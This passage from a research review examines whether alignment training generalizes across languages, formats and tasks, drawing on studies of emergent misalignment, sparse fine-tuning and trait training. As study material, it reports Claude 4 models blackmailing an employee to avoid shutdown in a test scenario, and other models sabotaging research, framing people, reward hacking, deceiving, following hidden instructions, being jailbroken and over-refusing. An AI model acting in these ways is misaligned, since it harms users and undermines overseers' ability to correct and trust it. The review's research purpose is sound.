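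If similar representations make transfer possible, one might expect more similar representations to produce more transfer. von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, found otherwise in a controlled study of pretraining. They trained 39 models with about a billion parameters each on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, some on one language and some on English plus one other. They varied only the *tokenizer*, which splits text into tokens. A tokenizer that reserves few tokens for Arabic, for instance, breaks Arabic words into many small pieces. (The "alignment" in the title is the similarity of representations between languages and has nothing to do with safety.)

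The team measured that similarity by how often a sentence and its translation were each other's closest match in the activations. Tokenizers that gave the second language more of the vocabulary raised this score substantially in the first half of the network. They also increased the overlap between the neurons that store facts in the two languages. To measure this overlap, the team switched off the 100 neurons most important for a fact in one language and recorded the damage to the same fact in the other language. They then divided this by the damage from switching off the other language's own top 100 neurons. For English and Arabic, the ratio rose from 0.10 with the worst tokenizer to 0.33 with the best, after a correction for general damage to recall.

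Transfer hardly changed between tokenizers. The team measured it by testing whether a bilingual model predicted, say, Arabic text better than an Arabic-only model that had read the same amount of Arabic. Adding English made predictions in the other language slightly worse on average, by 0.2% to 0.7% depending on the tokenizer, and chance could explain the differences between tokenizers. With every tokenizer, adding English improved predictions for French, left them about the same for German, and made them worse for Arabic and Chinese.

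This counts against the simple claim that more sharing gives more transfer, because the languages shared more of their working neurons with no measurable gain. But every bilingual model was dense, so the amount of weight sharing available to the two languages was always the same. The study also measured how well models predict general text, and a specific behaviour taught in English after pretraining might respond differently. Each configuration had only one training run. Among the earlier studies that von Rad and colleagues review, one found that similarity and transfer rise together, while two found that similarity can increase without more transfer.

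### Training a few entries in a large memory

The language experiments changed which parts of a network two inputs pass through. Lin and colleagues instead changed how many inputs use the weights that fine-tuning updates, and measured what the model forgot. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model had one memory layer. They rewrote 1,000 trivia questions as statements, paraphrased each one enough times to fill a training batch, and taught the model these facts in sequence.

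A batch reads thousands of entries or more, and the method trains only a few hundred of them. It gives each entry i a score:

score(i) = (c_i / C) × log((B + 1) / (b_i + 1))

Here c_i is the number of times the batch reads entry i, and C is the total number of reads in the batch. B is the number of background batches of ordinary pretraining text, here 1,000, and b_i is the number of background batches that read entry i at least once. An entry that receives 1% of the reads in the new batch and never appears in the background scores 0.01 × log(1,001), or about 0.07. An entry that receives 5% of the reads but appears in every background batch scores zero. Search engines use the same formula, known as TF-IDF, to find words distinctive of a document.

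At each step, the team trained only the 500 highest-scoring entries and froze the rest of the model. This training lowered the model's score on NaturalQuestions, an unrelated set of factual questions, by 11%. The score fell by 71% when they trained a standard model with LoRA and by 89% when they trained all of a standard model's weights. All three models learned the new facts about equally well.

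Training every entry the model reads for a batch caused more forgetting, even though these are only a fraction of the table. Some of them serve general purposes, such as helping to predict grammar, and the model also reads them when answering unrelated questions. The background comparison therefore prevents much of the forgetting. Choosing the 500 most-read entries without it taught the facts about as well but caused more forgetting.

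Some of the gap between 11% and 89% comes from other differences. The team used the best optimizer for each method, which was plain gradient descent for the memory layer and AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the others. When all the methods used AdamW, sparse training still learned as well and forgot less, but its advantage was smaller. The memory model also began with better factual knowledge than the standard one. This doesn't explain the result by itself, because the same memory model forgot far less when sparse training limited the updates than when all of its weights were trained.

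Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried the method on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model pretrained without memory layers. They replaced some of its feed-forward networks with memory layers, trained those layers on general conversations to repair the damage caused by the replacement, and then taught the model trivia. With sparse training, the model again learned the new material, and its other abilities suffered less than with full fine-tuning. They also tried a second scoring rule, based on how far an entry's share of reads departs from its usual share. With this rule, the model forgot slightly more than with the original rule on one dataset and less on another.

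The same four researchers ran a more careful comparison, using multiple-choice medical questions, in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026). This time they kept the original feed-forward networks and added memory layers beside them. Sparse training with the second rule raised medical accuracy from 34.4% to 36.9%, while accuracy on unrelated trivia slipped from 25.6% to 25.2%. LoRA raised medical accuracy to 39.0% but lowered trivia accuracy to 19.3%, and full fine-tuning raised medical accuracy to 39.8% but lowered trivia accuracy to 16.3%.

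Here the sparse method both learned less and forgot less, so part of its advantage may come from changing the model less. One variant supports this reading. When the researchers also let training adjust how strongly the model used the memory, medical accuracy rose to 37.8%, but trivia accuracy fell to 22.3%. Replacing the feed-forward networks, as in their earlier paper, gave the worst trade-off, gaining only about one point on the medical questions and losing 5 to 8 points on trivia.

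LoRA's results also show why counting updated weights can mislead. In the medical experiment, LoRA trained about 9 million weights, compared with about 494 million for full fine-tuning, yet it still lost more than 6 points on trivia. LoRA's weights affect every token, while most inputs use few of the roughly 1.4 million weights that sparse training changed per step. The share of inputs that use an updated weight may predict side effects better than the number of updated weights.

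These experiments measure whether a model learns facts and keeps its old knowledge and abilities. None of the three papers tests whether a trained refusal, or any other trained general behaviour, spreads to another language or format. Lin and colleagues came closest, by training on statements and testing with questions. To answer correctly, the model had to read at least one trained entry while processing the question. The team therefore counted the entries that a question shared with every paraphrase of its fact, and typically found 100 to 500. The question about the name of the cat in the television comedy *Rising Damp* shared 169, and training as few as 25 entries per step was enough for the model to answer.

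Using a fact learned from a statement to answer a question requires much less generalization than applying a refusal learned in an English chat to a Swahili tool call. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) reports that even in ordinary fine-tuning, models can memorise new facts quickly and still fail to apply them in reasoning tasks.

Sparse training might limit the spread of a refusal between languages or leave it intact. The scoring rule favours memory entries that the model rarely reads when processing ordinary text, which could keep learning narrow. But harmful requests are also rare in ordinary text, so if the model reads the same entries about poison for English and Swahili requests, the rule could select the entries that carry refusal between the two languages. If the model organises its memory mainly by language, the refusal would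 stay in English. Researchers could check this with little compute, before training anything, by recording which entries the model reads for translated requests.

### Bad behaviour in sparser models

Emergent misalignment is useful for testing how broadly training generalizes because the trained behavior is so different from the behavior tested. A model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may go on to give malicious answers about everyday matters. This can happen even with rank-1 LoRA adapters, the smallest possible, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). These adapters change few weights, but they affect every token because they are applied to the whole input. If broad misalignment spreads because all inputs use the updated weights, it should be weaker in mixture-of-experts models, where many of the updated weights are used for only some tokens.

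*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, tested this by fine-tuning each of three models on insecure code and on unsafe medical advice, then measuring misalignment with the evaluations from earlier work. The researchers found less misalignment in the sparser models and suggest sparsity as a way to contain it.

The comparison is weak evidence about sharing, because the three models differ in nearly everything. Their published specifications show how closely the other differences follow sparsity:

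| Model | Experts per token | Share of experts active | Parameters active per token | Developer and release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 25% | 12.9 billion | Mistral, 2023 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 12.5% | 3.6 billion | OpenAI, 2025 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6.25% | 3.3 billion | Alibaba, 2025 |

The least sparse model is also the oldest and uses by far the most parameters per token. Each developer used its own pretraining data and safety training, and either could affect how easily later fine-tuning corrupts a model. With only three models, the predicted order would also appear by chance one time in six if sparsity had no effect. Using two training datasets doesn't solve this, since the same three models appear in both.

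Each expert may also get less training in a sparser model. If both models are fine-tuned on the same data for the same number of steps, and each router spreads tokens evenly, each expert in Mixtral processes a quarter of the tokens, while each expert in Qwen3 processes a sixteenth. A low rate of broad misalignment in Qwen3 could then mean that the model had learned less of the narrow task and so had little to generalize. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare models that write insecure code equally often.

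Larger comparisons show how much models vary for other reasons. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested 12 open models from four families, ranging from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, using several random seeds. It reproduced emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o but found it "far from universal" in the open models. With that much variation, a trend across only three models could easily be due to chance.

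Sparsity doesn't reliably prevent the effect either. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests two large mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which use about 9% and 4% of their parameters on each token. Training on insecure code lowered the alignment scores of both. Qwen3-235B-A22B has the same ratio of active to total experts as Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sparsest model in the workshop paper. Sparsity could still weaken the effect, since these models are also much larger and were trained with LoRA adapters.

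A model that scores low on the usual misalignment tests may also still give misaligned answers when the input contains a particular cue. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o models trained on mixtures of insecure code and harmless, helpful examples. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, they gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions. When the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the input) was about coding, the rate was 25%. The same kind of effect appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, a sparse mixture-of-experts model. So a sparse model that behaves well in ordinary conversation may still behave badly on inputs that resemble its training data.

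A behaviour trained into a sparse model may stay narrow for reasons other than separate weights. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn just the narrow task, although the general solution is more stable and more efficient. A network that uses the same weights for every input can therefore keep a behaviour narrow, so finding little spread in a sparse model doesn't establish that it shares less of what matters for generalization.

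Sparsity could plausibly help by keeping features apart. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, found that models with a smaller share of active experts tend to represent features more separately. Dense networks often pack several unrelated features into the same neurons, so training that changes one may disturb the others. If a sparser model stores insecure coding apart from its general attitude to users, training it on insecure code might not change that attitude. Nobody has yet tested whether feature separation is related to emergent misalignment in the same set of models.

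In the workshop paper's second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned specific experts on misaligned data. This is closer to a direct test because, within one model, the pretraining data, size and earlier safety training stay the same, and only the updated weights differ. Such comparisons deserve more weight than a trend across unrelated models.

### Designing a direct test

A direct test would give the same alignment training to models that differ only in how much of the network different inputs share, then test them on conditions that the training didn't include. Nobody appears to have published such a test as of December 2026.

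Researchers could pretrain several mixture-of-experts models on the same English and Swahili text, with 64 experts in each layer and 8 active per token. The two languages would share 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the experts, depending on the model, and divide the rest equally. Every model would have the same total size and the same number of weights active per token, but each language could choose from 32 experts per layer when none are shared and from 64 when all are. Keeping that number constant would require changing the total size, so the researchers should run a few models with total size held constant and a few with the number of available experts held constant, then check whether the conclusion changes.

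They would then train each pretrained model to refuse harmful requests in English chats, in three separate runs. One run would update all the weights, another only the experts, and the third only the parts common to all tokens, such as attention. The separate runs are needed because Wu and colleagues' results show that separation during pretraining can block transfer even when fine-tuning updates only shared weights. In the model with no shared experts, training only the experts on English can't change the Swahili answers, so any change would mean there is a mistake in the set-up.

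All the models should reach the same refusal rate on new English requests before anyone compares them in Swahili. Otherwise a model that learned less would appear to transfer less, a problem that also complicates the medical experiment with sparse memory. The held-out conditions should include Swahili chats, English tool calls and Swahili tool calls, and the alignment data should contain no refusals of these kinds. Pretraining text is harder to control because it may already contain Swahili refusals. One remedy is to also teach the models an invented rule, such as declining to discuss a made-up substance, because no pretraining text could have taught it.

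The tests also need controls for other explanations. A model with fewer experts available for Swahili may understand the language less well, so researchers should measure comprehension and score refusals separately from harmful content. They should include harmless requests that look harmful, to detect over-refusal. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* is a good template because it pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one and measures capability, coherence and refusal alongside misalignment. Some tests should also include cues from the training data, to catch behaviour that depends on those cues.

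With 500 harmful requests, a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so moderate differences between models would be easy to detect. Variation between training runs is probably a bigger problem. Five runs at each of the five levels of sharing would mean pretraining 25 models, fewer than the 39 that von Rad and colleagues trained. Their models took about 4,300 hours on Nvidia GH200 processors and 2,900 hours on Amazon's Trainium chips, which a well-funded university group could afford.

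If Swahili refusals rose steadily with the fraction of shared experts, that would be good evidence that more sharing gives more transfer. If refusals were equally common at every level of sharing whenever attention was trained, a fairly small shared part would be enough for transfer. If even the fully shared model understood the Swahili requests but mostly failed to refuse them, the researchers would have to look for the cause in how the model represents the requests or in the training data.

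Billion-parameter models may be too weak for this, since they might be too poor at Swahili to detect that a request is harmful and refuse it for that reason. An option that takes less compute is to start with one capable open model and vary only which weights alignment training updates. Gradient routing, which confines what a model learns from chosen data to chosen weights, could help with this. The test could measure how much transfer depends on updating shared weights. It could not measure the effect of separating weights by language during pretraining, because the model would already have learned to process English and Swahili with the same attention layers.

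## Training on some tasks and testing on others

Researchers have more often trained copies of one model on different data, then tested every copy on tasks that the data left out. The copies have the same architecture, so a training task and a test task share about as many parameters in one copy as in another. (Routing could differ somewhat if the model is a mixture of experts, and OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the designs of the models they used.) If one copy generalizes well and another doesn't, the amount of sharing is unlikely to be the reason. These experiments can't show that sharing is necessary, because every copy has shared parameters.

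### Rewarding good conduct in conversation

The broadest of these experiments is in OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). It started from fifteen desired traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible risks. A language model wrote conversations that test these traits in twelve domains, including health, law, engineering and creative writing, with a marking scheme for each. In one conversation, a user drafting a blog post about turmeric and Crohn's disease can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. The marking scheme rewards the assistant for plainly withdrawing the claim and not inventing another source.

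The team trained two copies of a model from the same starting point, using the same amount of compute. The baseline copy received only OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. The other copy received the same data with 5% replaced by trait conversations. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, this copy scored 0.607 out of 1, compared with 0.406 for the baseline.

They then ran both copies on 53 tests built independently of the trait conversations, covering deception, harmful requests, health advice and *reward hacking* (exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task). The trait-trained copy did better on 44 of them, and the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Of the other nine tests, three showed a significant decline and six showed no clear difference. Jagadeesh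 and colleagues don't name the nine, so readers can't check whether the declines have something in common.

Two further runs tested transfer between domains. In the first, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. This copy beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, by 11.3 points on average, with 14 significant improvements and one significant decline. On coding problems that nobody can solve honestly, it scored 0.400 for not cheating, compared with 0.136 for the baseline. On a test of deception in the model's written reasoning, it scored 0.663, compared with 0.595 for the baseline. Its gain on a general test of misalignment, from 0.840 to 0.877, could easily be due to chance.

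The second run used trait conversations from every domain except health and science. The model still improved on ten tests of physical and mental health, some of which use marking schemes written by physicians. Health was probably not a new subject for the model, though, because Jagadeesh and colleagues mention in a shorter account on OpenAI's blog that the company uses health data at several stages of its ordinary training. But the model had not been rewarded for the traits in a medical setting.

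### The same conversations with a different reward

As a control, the team trained another copy of the model on the same trait conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and for following instructions. This copy showed no significant improvement over the baseline on any of ten held-out tests, while the copy rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. Both copies started with the same weights and were given the same requests, so K in the formula for a single training step was initially the same for both. Only the error signal, which depends on the reward, differed. Shared parameters and relevant conversations were therefore not enough to produce the transfer.

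The gains may be smaller than they look, partly because the trait-trained copy refuses more often. It refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of the time in everyday chats, compared with 1.5%. To address this, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases where neither copy refused. The trait-trained copy still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by 0.110 on average. But seven of the 20 tests measure the traits it was trained on, and without them the average gain falls to about 0.06.

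The model may also have learned to recognise tests and behave well on them. Sixteen of the 53 tests used prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, which are harder to recognise. The trait-trained copy did better on 14 of these, but by an average of only 3.6 points. The average on the other 37 works out to about 11.5 points. The tests based on real traffic may have had less room for improvement, but 3.6 points is probably closer to the improvement users would notice.

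A third complication is that the trait-trained copy became more capable, solving 30.5% of the problems on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, compared with 23.4% for the baseline. Jagadeesh and colleagues reasonably present this as reassurance that the training did no damage. But a more capable model could also give better health advice for reasons unrelated to the traits.

The distance between the tests and the training is also debatable. A test for cheating at code and a conversation about an invented clinical trial look different, but both may depend on a general tendency to be honest. Jagadeesh and colleagues treat this as their main hypothesis. To look for such tendencies, they compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do slightly better on others, with an average correlation of 0.107. This is higher than chance would produce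 but still weak, so many behaviours could vary separately.

### Reasons, advice and near copies of the test

Anthropic's experiments began with a case in which training failed to transfer. In one fictional scenario, an AI agent reading a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some Claude 4 models responded by blackmailing him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent.

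Researchers tried several ways to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions. They tested it in three scenarios, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime, and measured how often it took the harmful action.

| Additional training data | Tokens | Average rate of harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
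| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows differ mainly in how the AI explains itself. The AI declines to do the harmful thing in both datasets, but the rate fell to about 3%, rather than 15%, when it also explained why in terms of its values. To get these better answers, the team added instructions to the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and strongly opposed to deception, and removed them before training.

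The advice data is less similar to the test. In it, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the AI only discusses the situation, with no tools and nothing at stake for itself. Training on this data matched the results of training on the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The advice data and the test differ in format and in who has to decide, but both concern whether a good goal justifies getting around the rules.

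The effect of the training depended heavily on how the advice was written. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. When the team skipped that step, the rate of harmful action was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. Training the same network on conversations about the right subject therefore had almost no effect without the improved answers.

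Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit of many situations unlike the three scenarios. Training on test-like dilemmas didn't improve the results, even with the larger dataset, while the model trained on advice did best overall. They found something similar in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on near copies of a test can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

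Small changes to the data or the scenario also changed the results. When the team added tool descriptions to ordinary harmlessness chats, the model improved faster on the agent scenarios, even though the chats never required the tools. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The weights are the same whichever name appears, so some of what the model learned seems to be tied to the character called Claude.

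### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. These texts contain no examples of the model answering anybody. Training on a large set of them reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a similar attempt that mostly failed. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose well, and another on 230,000 in which they choose badly. A third copy got neither. All three then received reasoning training on subjects such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

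On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on documents about good AIs at the top. In chat tests, the two copies trained on documents usually scored about the same. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better. When the three copies were tested as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

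The difference more likely comes from the reinforcement learning that followed than from the reasons included in Anthropic's stories, since OpenAI's documents also explain why the AI chose as it did. Anthropic's later reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, which the stories also encouraged. OpenAI's targeted problem solving, and much of the documents' effect disappeared during it. A character taught through stories might therefore need later training that keeps drawing on it. Nobody has followed both sets of documents with the same later training, so this remains a guess.

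Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The same post mentions Claude and other AI systems directing cyberattacks at real people and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's judgement is general and includes no success rate, but Lindsey's team investigates such incidents and sees more of Claude's training than outsiders do. *Teaching Claude Why* reports better results, but its researchers picked out the methods that had worked, so Lindsey's judgement deserves some weight against them.

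### One benchmark or several

Automated experiments can compare far more training methods than a human team could. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to fix ten failures, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a web page or document. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes on one processor to train a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

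For each failure, they tried to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. The score for a benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the original model scores 0.4 and the trained one 0.7, the method has closed half the gap. The agents' overall target was the geometric mean of these shares, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a large gain on one benchmark can't make up for no gain on another.

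To check whether the improvement generalized, the researchers used held-out tests that the agents never saw. The leading method beat the untrained model on these tests for all ten failures. The gains also held when the researchers applied selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. The held-out tests vary in difficulty. The test for instructions hidden in documents put the model in a new role as an agent with tools, while the test for power seeking only used new games from a benchmark that the agents were already optimizing for.

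The results were very different when the agents had only one benchmark to improve. On hidden instructions, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 2.0% on an unseen one, but made the model worse on another (−11.9%). Chen and colleagues repeated this with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Three teams, each with eight agents, worked on different benchmarks with the same model. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the winning methods changed the average score on the unseen ones by no more than 0.03. The model was dense in all these runs, and the transfer depended on how many kinds of example the agents' methods had to handle.

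The successful methods lowered the models' scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's check on general ability did not flag these drops because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The lower ability to follow instructions may have improved some of the safety scores, since a model that is worse at following instructions is also less likely to follow a harmful one.

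### When bad behaviour spreads

The clearest case of narrow training with broad effects is emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues, who discovered it in 2025, fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as praising the idea of AIs ruling over humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave essentially none.

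Their most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the request, so that the user asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as teaching a class on computer security. The model still learned to write the flawed code, but the broad misalignment largely vanished. The architecture and target answers were the same in both cases, but the answers implied that the assistant was deceiving its user in the first and helping a teacher in the second.

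The mathematics of training suggests one way this could happen. When a user has asked for insecure code, the model is already likely to write it, so training on it changes the model less. When nobody has asked, training can make such code more likely by turning the model into the kind of assistant that would write it, which also affects its other answers. Researchers have looked for such a change inside models.

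Misalignment also spreads unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that after narrow fine-tuning, a model's average harmlessness score could be as low as 73 on some questions and as high as 99 on others. How the model represented each question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of this variation. In most cases, misalignment increased as the model learned the narrow data more thoroughly.

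One of their results complicates the idea that the model adopts a bad character. They trained models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. The downvoted answers produced more misalignment, but the upvoted ones also produced some, even though good chemistry answers don't obviously suggest a malicious character. Some of the apparent spread of bad behaviour may instead be the loss of earlier safety training, which almost any narrow fine-tuning can cause.

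A model's earlier training also affects how far bad behaviour spreads. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. One had already been trained with reinforcement learning on the trait conversations, and the other had no reinforcement learning at all. Both learned to give bad advice, and their scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, fell by 0.31 and 0.35. Outside medicine, the trait-trained model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, while the other's fell by 0.36. On questions about the model's own goals and preferences, the drops were 0.07 and 0.46.

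So the effects of the same harmful data spread widely in one model and stayed mostly within medicine in the other. The comparison doesn't show that the trait conversations were responsible, because standard reinforcement learning might have protected the model just as well, as the team acknowledges. Either explanation has the same implication for the question of parameter sharing, because two models with the same architecture generalized very differently from the same data.

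### Does honesty carry over?

Most of the results so far concern harmful actions or a mixture of behaviours, and honesty may not generalize in the same way. The MASK benchmark measures honesty by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. For example, a small model may correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, then give a different answer to a user who offers a $200 tip for the answer they want.

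OpenAI's trait-trained model did better than its baseline on MASK and on DeceptionBench, a separate test of deception. This is encouraging, but the training rewarded truthfulness together with fourteen other traits, so it isn't clear that the truthfulness conversations caused the improvement.

Refusals are a bigger problem here than in the overall results. A model that declines to answer hasn't lied, so a more cautious model can do better on a deception test without its statements becoming any more truthful. On three of OpenAI's internal tests, covering deception in written reasoning, deception about images and secret rule-breaking, the trait-trained model refused 6 to 10 points more often than the baseline. In cases where neither model refused, the two were almost level:

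| Test | Baseline | Trait-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Deception in written reasoning | 0.613 | 0.610 |
| Deception about images | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Secret rule-breaking | 0.549 | 0.551 |

A fourth test, on deceptive use of tools, did show a gain, from 0.050 to 0.122, though both scores are very low. Leaving out refusals may be too strict, because the trained model might refuse in exactly the cases where the baseline would have lied. That would be a real improvement for users, though more in caution than in honesty. Results from other OpenAI models fit this reading. Of the seven traits the team measured, careful planning around risks best predicted a model's DeceptionBench score, ahead of truthfulness.

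Chen and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which the agents worked only on deception. The agents optimized Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on three parts of MASK and tested it on DeceptionBench, where it also improved. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while ideas from human researchers closed 20%. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of many attempts.

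In one of the methods, which trained a model for honesty, the agents recorded the model's own answers to neutral questions, then trained it to give the same answers under pressure. They also trained it to correct a false statement in a passage it was continuing. Training only on false statements might have taught the model to contradict everything, so they paired each one with a true statement in identical wording and trained the model to accept the true one. They updated only a small adapter on the attention layers and left the feed-forward networks unchanged. The same method would be easy to try on the shared attention layers of a mixture-of-experts model.

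Honesty carried over less well to open conversation. In the study's automated audits, one model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The winning method for deception lowered the score from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way to 1. For hidden instructions, the winning method lowered it from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way. A method from the middle of the deception rankings scored 5.4, about the same as the winner, so the winner's extra improvement on MASK had no visible benefit in conversation.

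Training also seems to reduce dishonesty about uncertainty, where a model answers confidently without knowing. The agents optimized a 7-billion-parameter model on three benchmarks for this problem, and it improved on held-out science questions. A change of subject is a smaller step than the one from MASK to an open conversation. One fix may also undo another. Chen and colleagues warn that training a model to answer consistently, which can make it harder to pressure into a lie, can also reinforce bad tendencies it already has.

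## Testing safety behaviour in other languages and formats

A request for help making a poison means nearly the same thing in Swahili as in English, and its meaning changes little when the user sends it to an agent with tools instead of a chatbot. When researchers test on held-out tasks, they can disagree about how much a new task has in common with the training. Changing only the language or the format avoids this problem.

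If a model refuses a request in English chat but helps when the same request comes in another language or format, it may understand that version less well. Or it may understand the request but fail to connect it to refusal. Its alignment training may also have covered too few kinds of input, which could be why the connection is missing. All of these can happen in a dense model, where both versions run through the same weights.

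### Reducing toxicity with English examples

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six models to write less toxic text, using only English examples. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better text in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Each of their 24,576 pairs contained a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same prompt.

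They tested the models in 17 languages on around 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and sampled 25 short continuations of each. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic, averaged over the languages.

| Model | Weights trained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | All | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | All | 45.6% | 6.3% |
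| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | Adapters | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | Adapters | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | Adapters | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8 billion) | Adapters | 56.8% | 23.2% |

This is a clear case of transfer between languages. Even the two Llama models, which saw mostly English in pretraining, became much less toxic in other languages. The trained models wrote somewhat less fluently, and garbled text could score as less toxic, but the loss of fluency was probably too small to explain the drop in toxicity. The larger BLOOM model did as well as before the training on nearly all the reasoning and knowledge tests it was given in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese.

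Li and colleagues think toxicity fell less in the larger models because those models were trained through adapters containing under 2% of their weights. That is plausible, but it isn't evidence that sharing more parameters increases transfer between languages, because every language uses the adapter. The adapter-trained models may have learned less from the English examples.

In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. The drop in each language correlated strongly with how well the model could match sentences in that language with their English translations. But Li's team compared different languages, and a language with little pretraining text is likely to have both poor matching and poor transfer. The amount of text could therefore explain the correlation without similar representations causing transfer. If so, the result may be compatible with the pretraining study by von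 Rad and colleagues, which changed only the tokenizer and found that more similar representations did not increase transfer.

Preference training also doesn't always carry over between languages. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on mostly English preferences made models worse at answering questions in other languages. They also cite a study in which reward models trained in English worked for summaries in other languages. That gives some support for scoring Swahili answers with an English-trained reward model, though judging whether an answer is harmful may be harder than judging a summary.

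### Teaching refusal in languages with little text

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, found much weaker results for refusal. They translated harmful requests into 18 languages and sent them to GPT-4. A second copy of GPT-4 sorted the answers into harmful, harmless and irrelevant. At most 2% of the relevant answers were harmful in the nine languages with plenty of text available, such as French, Chinese and Turkish, compared with 25% to 38% in the nine with little text, such as Igbo, Maori and Urdu.

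GPT-4 also gave irrelevant answers to between 18% and 35% of the requests in those nine languages. In Igbo, 72% of answers were relevant and 38% of those were harmful, so about 27% of all requests got a harmful answer. Poor understanding was clearly part of the problem, but GPT-4 often understood enough of a request to help with it.

The team then translated a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and trained Llama-2-7B on ten languages together, five with plenty of available text and five with little. In the table below, "Harmful" means the share of relevant answers that were harmful.

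| Version of Llama-2-7B | Harmful, much text | Harmful, little text | Relevant, much text | Relevant, little text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
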